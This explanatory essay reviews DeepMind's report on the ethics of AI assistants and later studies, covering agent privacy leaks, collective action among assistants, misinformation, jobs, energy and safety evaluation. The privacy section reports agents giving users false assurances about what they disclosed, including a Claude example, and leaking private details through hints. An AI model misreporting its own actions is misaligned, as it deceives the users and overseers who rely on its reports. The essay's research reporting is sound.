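One rater considered far fewer details necessary than the others did, and said a credit card application didn't need a social security number. This is technically correct, because non-citizens can use other identification. When the researchers told the model to follow this rater's preferences, leakage by that rater's standards fell from 17% to 1%, but utility fell from 83% to 51%. An assistant can thus follow the preferences of an unusually private user, but it may leave many of her forms unfinished.

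The results are encouraging for simple tasks under American norms. But eight raters can't represent a whole country, the forms had fixed fields, and no dishonest recipient tried to extract more information. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call the test a first step and want further experiments with people.

### What newer agents disclose

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that involved email, calendars, documents and other applications. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent development kit. The same model's rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points depending on the software framework around it. Repeating each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 points.

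These figures don't show that assistants have become worse since 2024. Guo and colleagues counted tasks with at least one leak instead of counting individual fields, and each task had about three details to protect. If each detail had an independent 50% chance of leaking, 88% of tasks would count as leaks. The researchers also designed the instructions to make leaks more likely without asking for private details, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing. A user creates a similar risk when she asks her assistant to send her manager a note that answers every possible question. Language models, not people, judged which disclosures were inappropriate.

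The differences between types of information are more useful to developers. Agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and social security numbers 29.4%, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. They seem to recognise obviously sensitive numbers better than ordinary facts that are sensitive only in context. The appointment is such a fact, and the calendar leaked more than any other source.

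An assistant can also disclose private information through hints. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents negotiated while holding private information. When the instructions only implied that it was private, GPT-4 disclosed it fully in 11.0% of cases and partially in 48.8%. If an assistant says the user can't meet because she "has to see someone about the headaches", a colleague can guess that she is going to the clinic even though the assistant didn't name it. Other agents may also make an assistant less discreet. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing others do so.

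*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models to disclose substantially less without reducing their performance on the task. It also describes the simpler protection of giving an agent only the data its task requires. The part of the assistant that writes to the employer could receive only the hours of the absence, so it could not reveal the diagnosis.

Users can't rely on an assistant to tell them whether it has kept their information private. *AgentTell* (2026) examined web-browsing agents, which can reveal facts about a user through the pages they open. In one test, Claude opened a guide for Premium subscribers, revealing the user's plan to the website. It then told the user that it had used the plan's name only internally. Agents gave explicit false assurances of this kind in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak. The website's access log showed what Claude had opened,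 so a record kept by separate software would give users better evidence than the assistant's own account.

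## What happens when millions of people use assistants

An assistant that keeps its user's secrets, gives her honest advice and books exactly what she wants can still leave other people worse off once enough of them also use assistants. Gabriel and Manzini opened their announcement of the 2024 report by asking readers to imagine millions of assistants interacting on people's behalf. Chapter 14, by Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, explains how those interactions could go wrong even if every assistant is aligned with its user. Chapters 15 to 18 cover access, misinformation, the economy and the environment.

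### Four tables for one dinner

In a *collective action problem*, the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member gains by defecting while the others cooperate.

Suppose 101 people in a town with 450 restaurant tables want to eat out on Friday, and each has an assistant. Dinner is worth £30 more to each person than it costs. An assistant can hold one table, or hold four until six o'clock so that its user can choose at the last minute, which is worth another £6 to her. But some other diners would have preferred one of the three spare tables to their own, so holding them costs the other 100 diners an average of 15p each, or £15 in total.

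| What one user's assistant does | Her benefit if the others hold one table each | Her benefit if the others hold four each |
|---|---|---|
| Holds one table | £30 | £15 |
| Holds four tables | £36 | £21 |
| Holds four and pays £5 for each late release | £21 | £6 |

Without a fee, holding four tables is £6 better for the user whatever the others do, so an assistant that serves only her will hold four. The other assistants face the same choice, and if they all hold four, each user gets £21 instead of £30 and the group loses £909. That afternoon the group holds 404 of the 450 tables but will use only 101, leaving 46 for anyone else who phones. Each assistant favours its user over society, but costs any other diner only 15p, so a tester who examined one assistant at a time could easily miss the problem.

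A *norm* is the easiest remedy to introduce. Developers could agree that an assistant holds only one table and releases it as soon as plans change. But the first company to break the agreement can offer its customers an extra £6 every Friday. Hughes and colleagues therefore want penalties to back up such rules, so that no provider gains by defecting. For instance, restaurants could refuse next Friday's booking, worth £30, to anyone they catch hoarding. A one-in-five chance of being caught would cancel the £6 gain, and a higher chance would make hoarding lose customers money on average.

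A *fee* works without any agreement between developers. A fee above £2 per late release would make holding three spare tables unprofitable. At £5, the hoarder pays £15, which equals the harm to the other diners. Someone with a sick relative might value the choice at £20 and still pay. But a rich user may also pay for a whim, while a poorer user with a better reason can't afford to.

A *protocol* between assistants can give users better options. If each assistant held one table and could swap it with another at six o'clock, users might get £4 worth of flexibility without blocking anyone, for a total of £34 each. A lone hoarder could still get £36, so the protocol also needs commitments. Hughes and colleagues point out that software can make commitments that others can verify. Each assistant could prove that it will hold one table if the rest do, and four if any of them doesn't. A hoarder would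 then get £21, so nobody would gain by starting. But one faulty assistant could cause every assistant in town to hoard, and swapping tables reveals where people plan to be.

Assistants can also bully people by committing to a choice first. In chapter 14's example, Rita likes Japanese food and Robert likes Italian. If Rita's assistant immediately books a sushi restaurant and refuses to change it, Robert has to go along or skip the meal. Hughes and colleagues expect the assistants that commit fastest and hardest to be the most successful for their users. This matters little between friends, but it would matter a great deal if Rita and Robert were politicians dividing a budget.

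Assistants that react to one another can quickly make a problem worse. On 6 May 2010, US share prices lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, and many experts blame trading algorithms that responded to each other's sales. An automatic pause, or *circuit breaker*, ended the fall. In the town, a shortage of tables might lead each assistant to hold six tables, which would deepen the shortage and lead each to hold eight. A booking system could respond by freezing new holds for ten minutes.

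Chapter 14 says that such feedback loops have "ample opportunity" to emerge, but it gives no rate or date, so no observation could prove it wrong. A prediction that assistants would raise the share of restaurant bookings that people cancel late could easily be checked against restaurants' records. In June 2026, Exame's *O Google DeepMind está preocupado* reported that Google DeepMind was still studying what might happen when millions of agents operate at once.

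### From bookings to societies of agents

Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini returned to the problem in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, written with James Evans of the University of Chicago. They recommend technical standards that let different companies' agents work together, certification before release, and a shared system for reporting incidents. They also suggest "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents. A regulatory agent could detect 404 holds for 101 dinners, which no single assistant would see. Their proposed starting point for oversight is that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. This rule wouldn't prevent the extra holds, because holding four tables is legal.

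*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) treats interacting agents as a separate economy, which it calls a "sandbox economy". Such an economy may be designed or may arise spontaneously, and its boundary with the human economy may be more or less permeable. The main reason to design an insulated one is to stop a crash among agents from spreading to people's jobs and savings. By default, agents join the existing economy without this protection.

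The market for restaurant bookings is spontaneous and highly permeable. A more insulated version might give each assistant 100 credits a month to bid for tables. If users couldn't buy credits or cash them in, a run on credits couldn't empty anyone's bank account, and rich users couldn't use their money to outbid poor ones. The assistants would still compete for real tables, though. A fully insulated economy would be useful for testing rules, but it couldn't book anyone a real table.

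By 2026, some Google researchers were writing about agents' combined abilities as well as their side effects. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejected the old idea that a single machine mind will improve itself until it surpasses humanity. In September, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, may instead arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The essay appeared at the DeepMind Institute, where Google DeepMind publishes its thinking on AGI.

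*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) reports their view that much of a network's intelligence lies in its rules, precedents and feedback. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, replies that accountability must then lie there too, and that a named person should be accountable for the whole system. This can work inside a company. In 2024, for example, a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. It is much harder in the town, where several developers' assistants each did what their users wanted and nobody designed the result.

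Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind propose safeguards for what they call "Patchwork AGI". According to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian news report, their plan extends the circuit breaker of chapter 14. Monitors would look for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, automatic stops would cut off suspicious exchanges, and every agent would carry a cryptographic identity tied to a responsible owner. The researchers concede that identities can be forged, that watching every exchange may cost too much, and that there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with general intelligence. Their hypothesis can be at least partly tested by giving the same problems to a group of agents and to its best single member.

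### Who gets a good assistant

The people who phoned the restaurants in vain had no assistant. Hughes and colleagues worry that people with assistants will come to favour one another, for example because meetings are easier to arrange with someone whose assistant replies immediately. Chapter 15, by A. Stevie Bergman, Renee Shelby and Iason Gabriel, covers unequal access more fully. One student may have no assistant to help with a college application, another may have one that often misunderstands her accent, and a third may have one that fills her form with errors. The third student is perhaps the worst off, because she may never find out why the college rejected her.

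Bergman and colleagues base their forecast on existing technology. In a 2021 study they cite, speakers of African American Vernacular English changed how they talked so that voice assistants would understand them, and some felt alienated. These changes also hide the fault from developers, who then receive mostly speech that the system can handle.

Access to a technology matters more when people can't opt out of using it. At the US border, migrants who didn't use the government's CBP One app had to meet a stricter standard to claim asylum. If a hospital accepted bookings only through AI assistants, a patient without a good assistant would have a similar problem.

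Bergman and colleagues want developers to aim for *liberatory access*, an idea from the disability justice movement that makes access a collective responsibility, so the patient wouldn't have to find her own way around a system that excludes her. They recommend *design for the margins*, in which developers identify the people who face the most risk with the least protection, study their legal and social circumstances, and involve them from the first idea, before adapting the product for everyone else. A team building a booking assistant might start with a deaf man who has a cheap phone and a poor connection. It would probably end up with a text service that uses little data, which would also suit a commuter on a train.

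The method is less helpful when needs conflict. Long spoken confirmations may protect a blind user from mistakes but confuse someone with a poor memory. Offering both versions costs money, and chapter 15 doesn't explain how a company should choose if it can't afford to serve every group well.

Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful about access. They note that software is cheap to copy and that billionaires use the same search engines as people on average incomes. The comparison may overstate how accessible assistants will be, since an agent that works for hours costs more to run than a search.

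Anyone can check the forecast of unequal quality by giving an assistant the same requests in several dialects and counting the errors. The broader forecast, that assistants will probably worsen inequality unless developers take precautions, is almost impossible to disprove, because if inequality fell, supporters of the forecast could credit the precautions.

### Misinformation from a trusted source

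Nahema Marchal, Gabriel and colleagues describe four risks in chapter 16. People may believe an assistant's mistakes because they trust it. An assistant may slant its answers to suit its users' politics. Plausible, easily produced text may fill the internet and make reliable sources harder to find. Propagandists may also run their own assistants, which would be harder to catch than ordinary fake accounts because each conversation is private and worded differently.

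Later experiments support parts of this. Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study showed that a chatbot can shift people's views on policy, and Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy tests showed that models tend to side with their users. But neither study measured whether the public now believes more falsehoods.

Agents have also become more able to publish, as Marchal and colleagues expected. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) describes agents that post content, make phone calls and pressure people "at machine speed". It mentions OpenClaw, software that gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions, and Moltbook, a chatroom only for agents. However, the harm from false posts depends more on how many people believe them than on how many are published. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars think the amount of misinformation on social media has been exaggerated, and that recent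 studies found no measurable effect of recommendation algorithms on political beliefs.

One of the remedies in chapter 16 is software that detects AI-generated text. An early OpenAI detector correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 articles were AI-written, it would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 written by people, so about three-quarters of the flagged articles would be human-written. Newer detectors may be better, but any detector's flags are less reliable when AI-written text is rare. False accusations also add to what researchers call the *liar's dividend*, in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake.

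Accurate assistants can cause a collective problem too. Suppose a council plans to close a library, and 50,000 residents ask their assistants about it. Each gets a sound summary of the same three articles, so almost nobody reads the local blogger who found an error in the council's figures. Marchal and colleagues call this *homogenisation*. Researchers could measure it by counting how many different sources a population's assistants draw on.

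Other forecasts are harder to assess. Chapter 14 warned that generative AI might worsen misinformation in the 2024 US presidential election, with consequences that were "hard to predict", a warning that almost any result would have fitted.

### Jobs and productivity

Chapter 17, by Conor Griffin, Juan Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, concludes that AI had not yet done major damage to employment overall. It treats a job as a set of tasks. AI may take over some tasks, help people with others and create new ones, so a job doesn't necessarily disappear when AI can do one of its tasks.

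The best workplace evidence in the chapter is a 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who gave an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer-service agents. The agents resolved 14% more issues an hour on average, and the less skilled workers gained most. The study measured output per hour, but employment also depends on demand. With the same improvement, a call centre with 100 staff could handle its existing calls with 88 people, putting 12 jobs at risk. It would still need all 100 if quicker answers led customers to call 14% more often.

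It is also unclear which workers gain most. Jia and colleagues found that the top performers among telephone sales staff benefited more from AI because they used it more creatively. An assistant might therefore narrow the gap between workers in one occupation and widen it in another.

Gains in one workplace are hard to extend to a whole economy. If assistants raised output by 14% in jobs that made up a tenth of the economy, total output would see a one-time rise of about 1.4%. Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. Even a 14% gain in every job would fall slightly short of that. People may also spend the savings on services such as care, where productivity grows slowly, and this would hold back average productivity growth.

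The Goldman Sachs estimate starts from "mass adoption", so no one can test it without first deciding when that has happened. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* quotes a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that has the same weakness. The forecast puts the value of generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year once agents are widely deployed.

More boldly, Griffin and colleagues predicted that demand for human programmers would stay robust even if AI wrote 80% or 90% of new code, partly because much of the economy had yet to move online. GitHub said in 2021 that the coding assistant it sells wrote about 30% of new code. The prediction is specific enough to test against vacancies and pay at firms where AI writes most of the code. Such a test should look at beginners separately, because firms could keep experienced programmers while hiring fewer new ones.

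*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* predicted that AI would change teachers' work more than it would reduce the number of teaching jobs. It cited an estimate that the world would be short of 69 million teachers by 2030, and noted that schools also teach children to get along with one another. A fall in the number of teachers would be evidence against this prediction only if schools had replaced teachers with AI, since a government can also cut posts to save money.

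Chapter 17 mainly recommended better monitoring and efforts to steer developers towards AI that helps workers. More recently, an essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas for the DeepMind Institute evaluated eleven policies for managing economic disruption. Google DeepMind is evidently taking large disruption more seriously, but its planning doesn't show that the disruption has begun.

### The energy cost of a prompt

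Each request to an assistant uses electricity, and the total depends on how many requests people make. Google's study *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to its Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television.

| Part of the system | Energy for the median prompt |
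|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Training, outside networks and users' own devices | Not counted |

Elsworth and colleagues counted more of the energy use than many earlier studies had. Counting only the chips at the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. They also had real data on use, whereas outsiders had to guess, and published estimates for similar prompts differed by a factor of ten or more. But all the data came from Google's internal records, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

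The median is also a poor guide to total energy use. The researchers calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt as the median. If one model answered 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a second answered 30% at 1 Wh, and a third answered 10% at 10 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 1.44 Wh, six times as high. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the mean, which is reasonable for describing a typical user. But calculating the whole service's electricity use requires the mean, which they didn't publish.

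The emissions figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt includes credit for the clean energy Google buys. Using the average emissions of the grids that supplied its data centres in 2024 instead, the figure would be about 0.09 grams.

The energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, mostly because models became more efficient. Growth in use can cancel such savings, especially when assistants start to carry out tasks. If an agent made 50 calls to a model to plan a holiday, each using as much energy as the median prompt, the task would use 12 Wh, more than the 8 Wh that the median prompt used in May 2024. A hundred million such tasks a day would need an average of 50 megawatts. The number of calls is only an illustration, and the energy a real agent uses for a task would have to be measured separately.

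Hughes and colleagues suggest that assistants could also help the environment by running household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Moving one washing-machine cycle to a windy night shifts 1,000 Wh, about as much electricity as 4,200 median prompts use. But if a million assistants pick the same cheap hour, they will create a new peak in demand, and power companies may have to burn gas to meet it. The assistants would need to spread out their start times, even though each user would prefer the cheapest hour.

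## Testing the model, its use and its effects on society

Many of the harms that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* predicts would appear only when people use an assistant, and some only when a whole city uses one. In Chapter 19, which covers how to test for these harms, Laura Weidinger, Maribeth Rauh and colleagues conclude that for most subjects in the report, tests either didn't exist in 2024 or were too narrow, a shortfall they call an *evaluation gap*.

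Evaluating a system requires choosing what to test for, how to measure it and what result is good enough. A developer worried about misinformation could count an assistant's false statements, measure how often users believe them, or track how far they spread. An assistant could do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measure affects which harms the developer finds.

### Three layers

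Chapter 19 uses a framework that many of the same researchers had published six months earlier in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023). The framework's central idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each part of a system separately and consider the whole safe if every part passed. This approach came from industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. It works badly for software that people use in many different ways, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The framework therefore has three layers, each covering more of the system's surroundings.

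| Layer | Question | Methods | Who is best placed to test | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What does the system produce, and how reliably? | Human raters, benchmarks (fixed tasks with scored answers), deliberate attempts to make it fail | The model's developer, and outside auditors | Whether anyone comes to harm |
| Human interaction | What happens to the people who use it? | Experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | The company that builds the product, and public authorities | Effects that appear only with wide use |
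| Systemic impact | What happens to society, the economy and the environment? | Pilot projects, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments, civic groups and specialists in the field concerned | Often, whether the system caused the change |

The methods within a layer also have different weaknesses. Benchmarks need few resources and can be run often, but they cover only the failures their designers thought of. A laboratory experiment can establish that an assistant changed people's behaviour, though they might behave differently at home. Records of real use avoid that problem but rarely reveal causes. Weidinger and colleagues recommend combining methods. They also say that tests of human interaction always need human participants, so by their standard the simulated conversations in AnthroBench test only capability.

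### A medication assistant in a city of one million

Suppose a company offers people in a city of one million an assistant that gives advice about medicines. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company gives the assistant 1,000 exam questions, and it answers 980 correctly. The assistant may still be unsafe, because an overall score of 98% can include much lower accuracy on some groups of questions. If 900 questions were in English and 100 in Spanish, the assistant could have answered 891 correctly in English (99%) and only 89 in Spanish (89%). Every error also lowers the score by the same amount, whether the assistant sends a healthy person to a pharmacist or recommends a fatal dose. And each exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, while a patient may leave some out.

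The company then recruits 500 people and asks them to imagine that they have a sore knee, take a blood thinner and have noticed dark stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The right decision is to see a doctor urgently. Of the 400 people who mention the stools, the assistant sends 392 to a doctor. The other 100 forget the stools or describe them as an upset stomach. The assistant asks 40 of them enough questions to discover the danger, but tells the other 60 to take paracetamol and rest the knee.

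The assistant has now told 432 people to see a doctor, but 54 of them decide to wait. Eight of the 68 who got bad advice go to a doctor anyway, so 386 people (77%) make the right decision. A comparison group of 500 gets only the leaflet that comes with the blood thinner, which lists dark stools as a warning sign, and 430 of them (86%) decide to see a doctor. The assistant passed the first layer with 98%, yet the people who used it made the right decision less often than those who had only the leaflet. An examiner might even mark 60 of the bad answers as correct, because paracetamol is reasonable advice for the question those people typed.

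The company retrains the assistant to ask about warning signs and to recommend a doctor when in doubt. In a new study of the same problem, 470 of 500 people make the right decision, so the company releases the assistant. But the study includes nobody who could safely have stayed at home.

The city's clinics have 12,000 appointments each working day and usually fill 11,500. The assistant attracts 200,000 users, and its caution leads to an average of 1,250 needless visits each working day. That is fewer than two a year for each user, so hardly anyone would notice. But patients now need 12,750 appointments a day, so the queue grows by 750 people a day. If nothing changes, 90,000 people will be waiting after 120 working days, and a new patient without an emergency will wait seven and a half working days longer, even if she has never used the assistant.

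In practice, some patients would give up and the clinics would adapt. An assistant with identical results in the exam and the user study might instead prevent 1,250 needless visits a day by reassuring people who would otherwise have gone to a clinic. The company can't tell which will happen until it studies people who don't need a doctor and compares the number of extra visits with the clinics' capacity.

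### How existing tests were distributed

To measure the evaluation gap, the Google DeepMind researchers collected the safety tests they knew had been applied to generative AI as of 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the tests covered the capability layer, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the earlier review's search to 15 December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 tests. Of these, 95 covered representation and toxicity, which includes stereotypes and hateful text, up from 83. The fewest tests covered malicious use, human autonomy (which includes manipulation and overreliance) and social, economic and environmental harm. These are among the main subjects of the 2024 report. The reviewers found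 only four tests of audio and none of video.

Even the best-covered area had large gaps. Of the 95 tests, 21 measured bias through links between gender and occupation, for instance whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Few tests considered age, religion or disability. Rauh and colleagues describe how this narrow approach spread from two popular tests, Winogender and Winobias. These originally dealt with a specific problem in language processing, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused them to assess bias in general, and people who tested image generators copied the idea.

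The counts probably understate how much testing of human interaction goes on, because companies often don't publish their user research. But outsiders can't use unpublished results to judge whether a product is safe. The counts also give a small benchmark the same weight as a large experiment, such as the later manipulation study.

These figures describe the end of 2023. Trials of companionship, sycophancy and manipulation have since filled part of the gap, but later papers still describe a similar imbalance. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that most safety tests examine single responses to prompts written by researchers, and that tests involving people or longer conversations tend to assume that the user is malicious.

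*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that participants in safety tests usually judge a model's answers rather than use them. In one of its examples, Google asked experts whether Gemini had accurately answered 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts could spot a dangerous answer, but this method doesn't measure how much the answer would help someone trying to cause harm.

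One reason for the imbalance is that experiments with users are hard to run. Chapter 19 points out that they require time, participants, skill in experimental design and an ethics review, which some AI developers are poorly equipped to provide. It suggests giving the experiments to the user-testing teams that most companies with consumer products already have. For example, a team that watches people try out a new menu could also check whether they mention their symptoms.

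### Whether a test measures the right thing

More tests will help only if they measure what they are meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon", a stereotype that is hardly harmful. They also cite work on the "benchmark lottery", in which a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another meant to measure the same thing.

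*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) adapts a method from political science. Testers define a concept precisely, write a procedure for recognising it, and then apply the procedure to particular cases. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to treat the setting and the metric as carefully as the concept. For the medication assistant, "safe" might mean causing no serious harm that a pharmacist would have prevented. The setting might be adults typing in Spanish on their phones, and the metric might be the number of dangerous answers instead of the percentage of correct ones.

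Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and that treating it as one would let people with different perspectives join the debate over the concepts being measured. For example, a nurse who can't read an assistant's code can still point out that a proposed definition of "safe" ignores needless medical visits.

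In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Metrics should relate to real-world performance, testers should keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and shared norms. In the medication example, the company could check whether exam scores predict the results of user studies. If they don't, it could write new questions that leave out important symptoms, as patients do. A regulator could then require every company to use the improved exam.

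The comparison with pharmaceuticals is limited because a drug stays the same after a regulator approves it, while a company can update an assistant overnight. Earlier test results may then no longer apply, so regulators would need rules about which updates require new tests.

### Testing for moral competence

Some tests require more than checking whether an answer is right. In 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They define *moral performance* as producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* as producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

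Suppose a man asks the medication assistant how to crush a sleeping pill into his mother's dinner without her knowledge, and it refuses. The assistant has performed well, but it may have refused because she hasn't consented, or only because the request resembles examples of poisoning in its training data. If the resemblance is the cause, the assistant may also refuse a woman who has trouble swallowing and wants to crush her own pill, and it may help the man if he words his request more innocently.

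Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test might reword the man's request, while keeping his mother unaware, to try to trick the assistant into helping. A confirmatory test might change only the fact that matters, by saying that she asked him to crush the pill, and check that the assistant's answer changes too. Passing many such pairs of tests would be better evidence that consent affects the assistant's answers.

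Moral decisions can depend on many considerations, so testers can't always isolate one in this way. People also disagree about some of these considerations. Families in different countries may reasonably differ over whether to tell an elderly patient everything about her illness, and a test with a single correct answer would penalise an assistant for respecting one of these views. Haas and colleagues say that AI deployed globally needs a new standard because of moral pluralism.

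What produces a model's good advice matters because nobody can test every request. Haas and colleagues argue that moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform well morally at scale, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works. This argument is strong for an assistant that handles all kinds of requests, but weaker for one that only reminds people to take their pills, because the developer could test most of the situations a pill reminder will meet.

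Researchers also disagree about what moral competence is. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which leaves out why a model acts as it does. A model that refuses the man's request for the wrong reason might pass a test based on this definition and fail one based on the *Nature* paper's. Kilov and colleagues do agree that existing tests have significant shortcomings.

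### Timing, transfer and independence

Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers can start assessing systemic impact early, because they don't have to work through the layers in order. A developer can study how similar technologies affected society before it trains a model, and it can run a pilot before a full release. The most obvious objection to testing systemic impact is that it comes too late, and they accept that assessments after release can't prevent the first harm. The queue at the clinics, for example, develops over months, long after the company has decided to release the assistant.

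Whether a pilot reveals the problem depends on where its users live. Suppose the company starts with 20,000 users, who make 125 needless visits a day. If they are spread across the city, no queue will form, because the city's clinics have 500 spare appointments a day. If they all live in one district of 100,000 people, whose clinics have 50 spare appointments a day, a queue will grow by 75 a day and the company will notice within weeks. Even this pilot could mislead, because people and institutions may react differently once everyone has an assistant.

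Developers can also update software after release, so evidence gathered then is more useful than it would be for a bridge. But an update changes only what the software does. If the city has closed its nurse-staffed telephone advice line because so many residents use the assistant, improving the assistant won't reopen the line.

Another objection is that results from one setting don't apply to another. In a city where seeing a doctor costs £60, the cautious assistant might cause fewer needless visits, but more people in danger would probably ignore its advice. Weidinger and colleagues concede that studies of a specific product often don't extend to other systems, and that participants in experiments tend to be educated people from rich democracies. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore think researchers should specify the setting of every result, so that readers can judge how closely it resembles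 their own.

Some findings are more likely than others to hold in a new place. Patients probably leave out symptoms almost everywhere, although the share who do so will vary. A company entering a new city could therefore keep the questions about warning signs but measure again how many people follow the advice. It can't repeat such measurements for every group and every use. Chapter 19 suggests mapping the steps people might take with an assistant and starting with high-risk uses, such as medical and legal advice. This is a sensible way to set priorities, though it leaves apparently harmless uses untested for longer.

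The objection that developers test their own products is harder to answer. A company has an interest in passing its own tests, and it can do so without making the product safer. If it keeps adjusting an assistant until the assistant scores 98% on the same 1,000 questions, the assistant may only have become better at those questions. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want separate people to run the tests that assure the public, and to keep those tests secret from the developers.

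Outside testers need access, however. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they test commercial models, because companies' terms of service discourage such testing. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but these have too little money and aren't independent of the companies' interests. The paper proposes that major developers commit to legal and technical protection for good-faith research.

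The law can also help. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The Act also gives a public body, the AI Office, a mandate to evaluate models itself, so evaluation need not be left to the companies alone.

The framework gives outsiders the leading role in testing systemic impact, but companies hold much of the evidence. The clinics can see that their queue is growing, but only the company knows how many people its assistant sent to them, so neither can establish the cause alone. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that companies have useful data of this kind. Public testers would need a right to obtain it in a form that doesn't reveal individual patients' questions.

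### What tests will still miss

In Chapter 19, Weidinger and colleagues accept that no set of tests can be complete. Developers usually test the uses they intend, but people find others. A user might ask the medication assistant for the right dose for her dog, or grow attached to an assistant designed for office work. Some harms are also hard to trace after they occur. The chapter's example is social media and eating disorders in teenagers, a link people suspected long before there was good evidence for it.

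Some tests require information that it is better not to collect. To check whether the medication assistant works equally well for undocumented migrants, the company would have to find out which users are undocumented, and a leak of that list could do more harm than the faults the test was meant to find. Interviewing volunteers through an organisation they trust would be safer but would give less precise figures.

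Tests also can't determine how safe an assistant needs to be. Twenty wrong answers in 1,000 might be acceptable for advice about hay fever but not about blood thinners. Weidinger and colleagues want legitimate institutions or inclusive public deliberation to set such limits, which raises the same disagreements as choosing principles for alignment. They also say that results must have consequences. A user study offers patients little protection if the company would release the assistant whatever the results.

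For harms that testing misses, chapter 19 recommends keeping records of accidents, giving injured people a way to seek redress, and designing systems so that developers can correct or withdraw parts of them. For example, a pharmacist who sees three patients in a week with the same bad advice from an assistant about a drug could report it, and the company could switch off advice about that drug while it investigates.

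## What Google's rules and tests for Gemini share with the report

Gabriel and his colleagues hoped that people who build AI assistants would use their report, and Google was building one. Google's published rules for Gemini resemble the report's recommendations in several places. It is hard to tell whether the report led to any of these rules, because Google had other reasons to adopt most of them.

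### What would count as influence

The case for influence would be strong if a Google document, or an employee with direct knowledge, credited the report with a particular rule, and if that rule appeared after April 2024, matched the report in detail and had no better explanation, such as an older rule, a law or a competitor's practice.

A similarity between Gemini's rules and the report is alone weak evidence of influence, because sensible people often arrive at the same rule independently. The more unusual the shared rule, the stronger the evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the report influenced Gemini, and then learns that Gemini may not claim to be human. If 95% of developers who followed the report would adopt that rule, but so would 90% of those who had never heard of it, the observer's estimate rises only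 to 51%. Suppose the observer learns instead that Gemini must disclose who paid for each recommendation. If 20% of developers who followed the report would adopt that rule and only 2% of other developers would, the estimate rises to 91%.

A Google rule from 2023 can't have come from the published report, which appeared in 2024, but it could have come from the same people. In Google's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Gabriel said the report took almost two years of collaboration, so its authors could already have been persuading colleagues in 2023.

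### What Google has claimed

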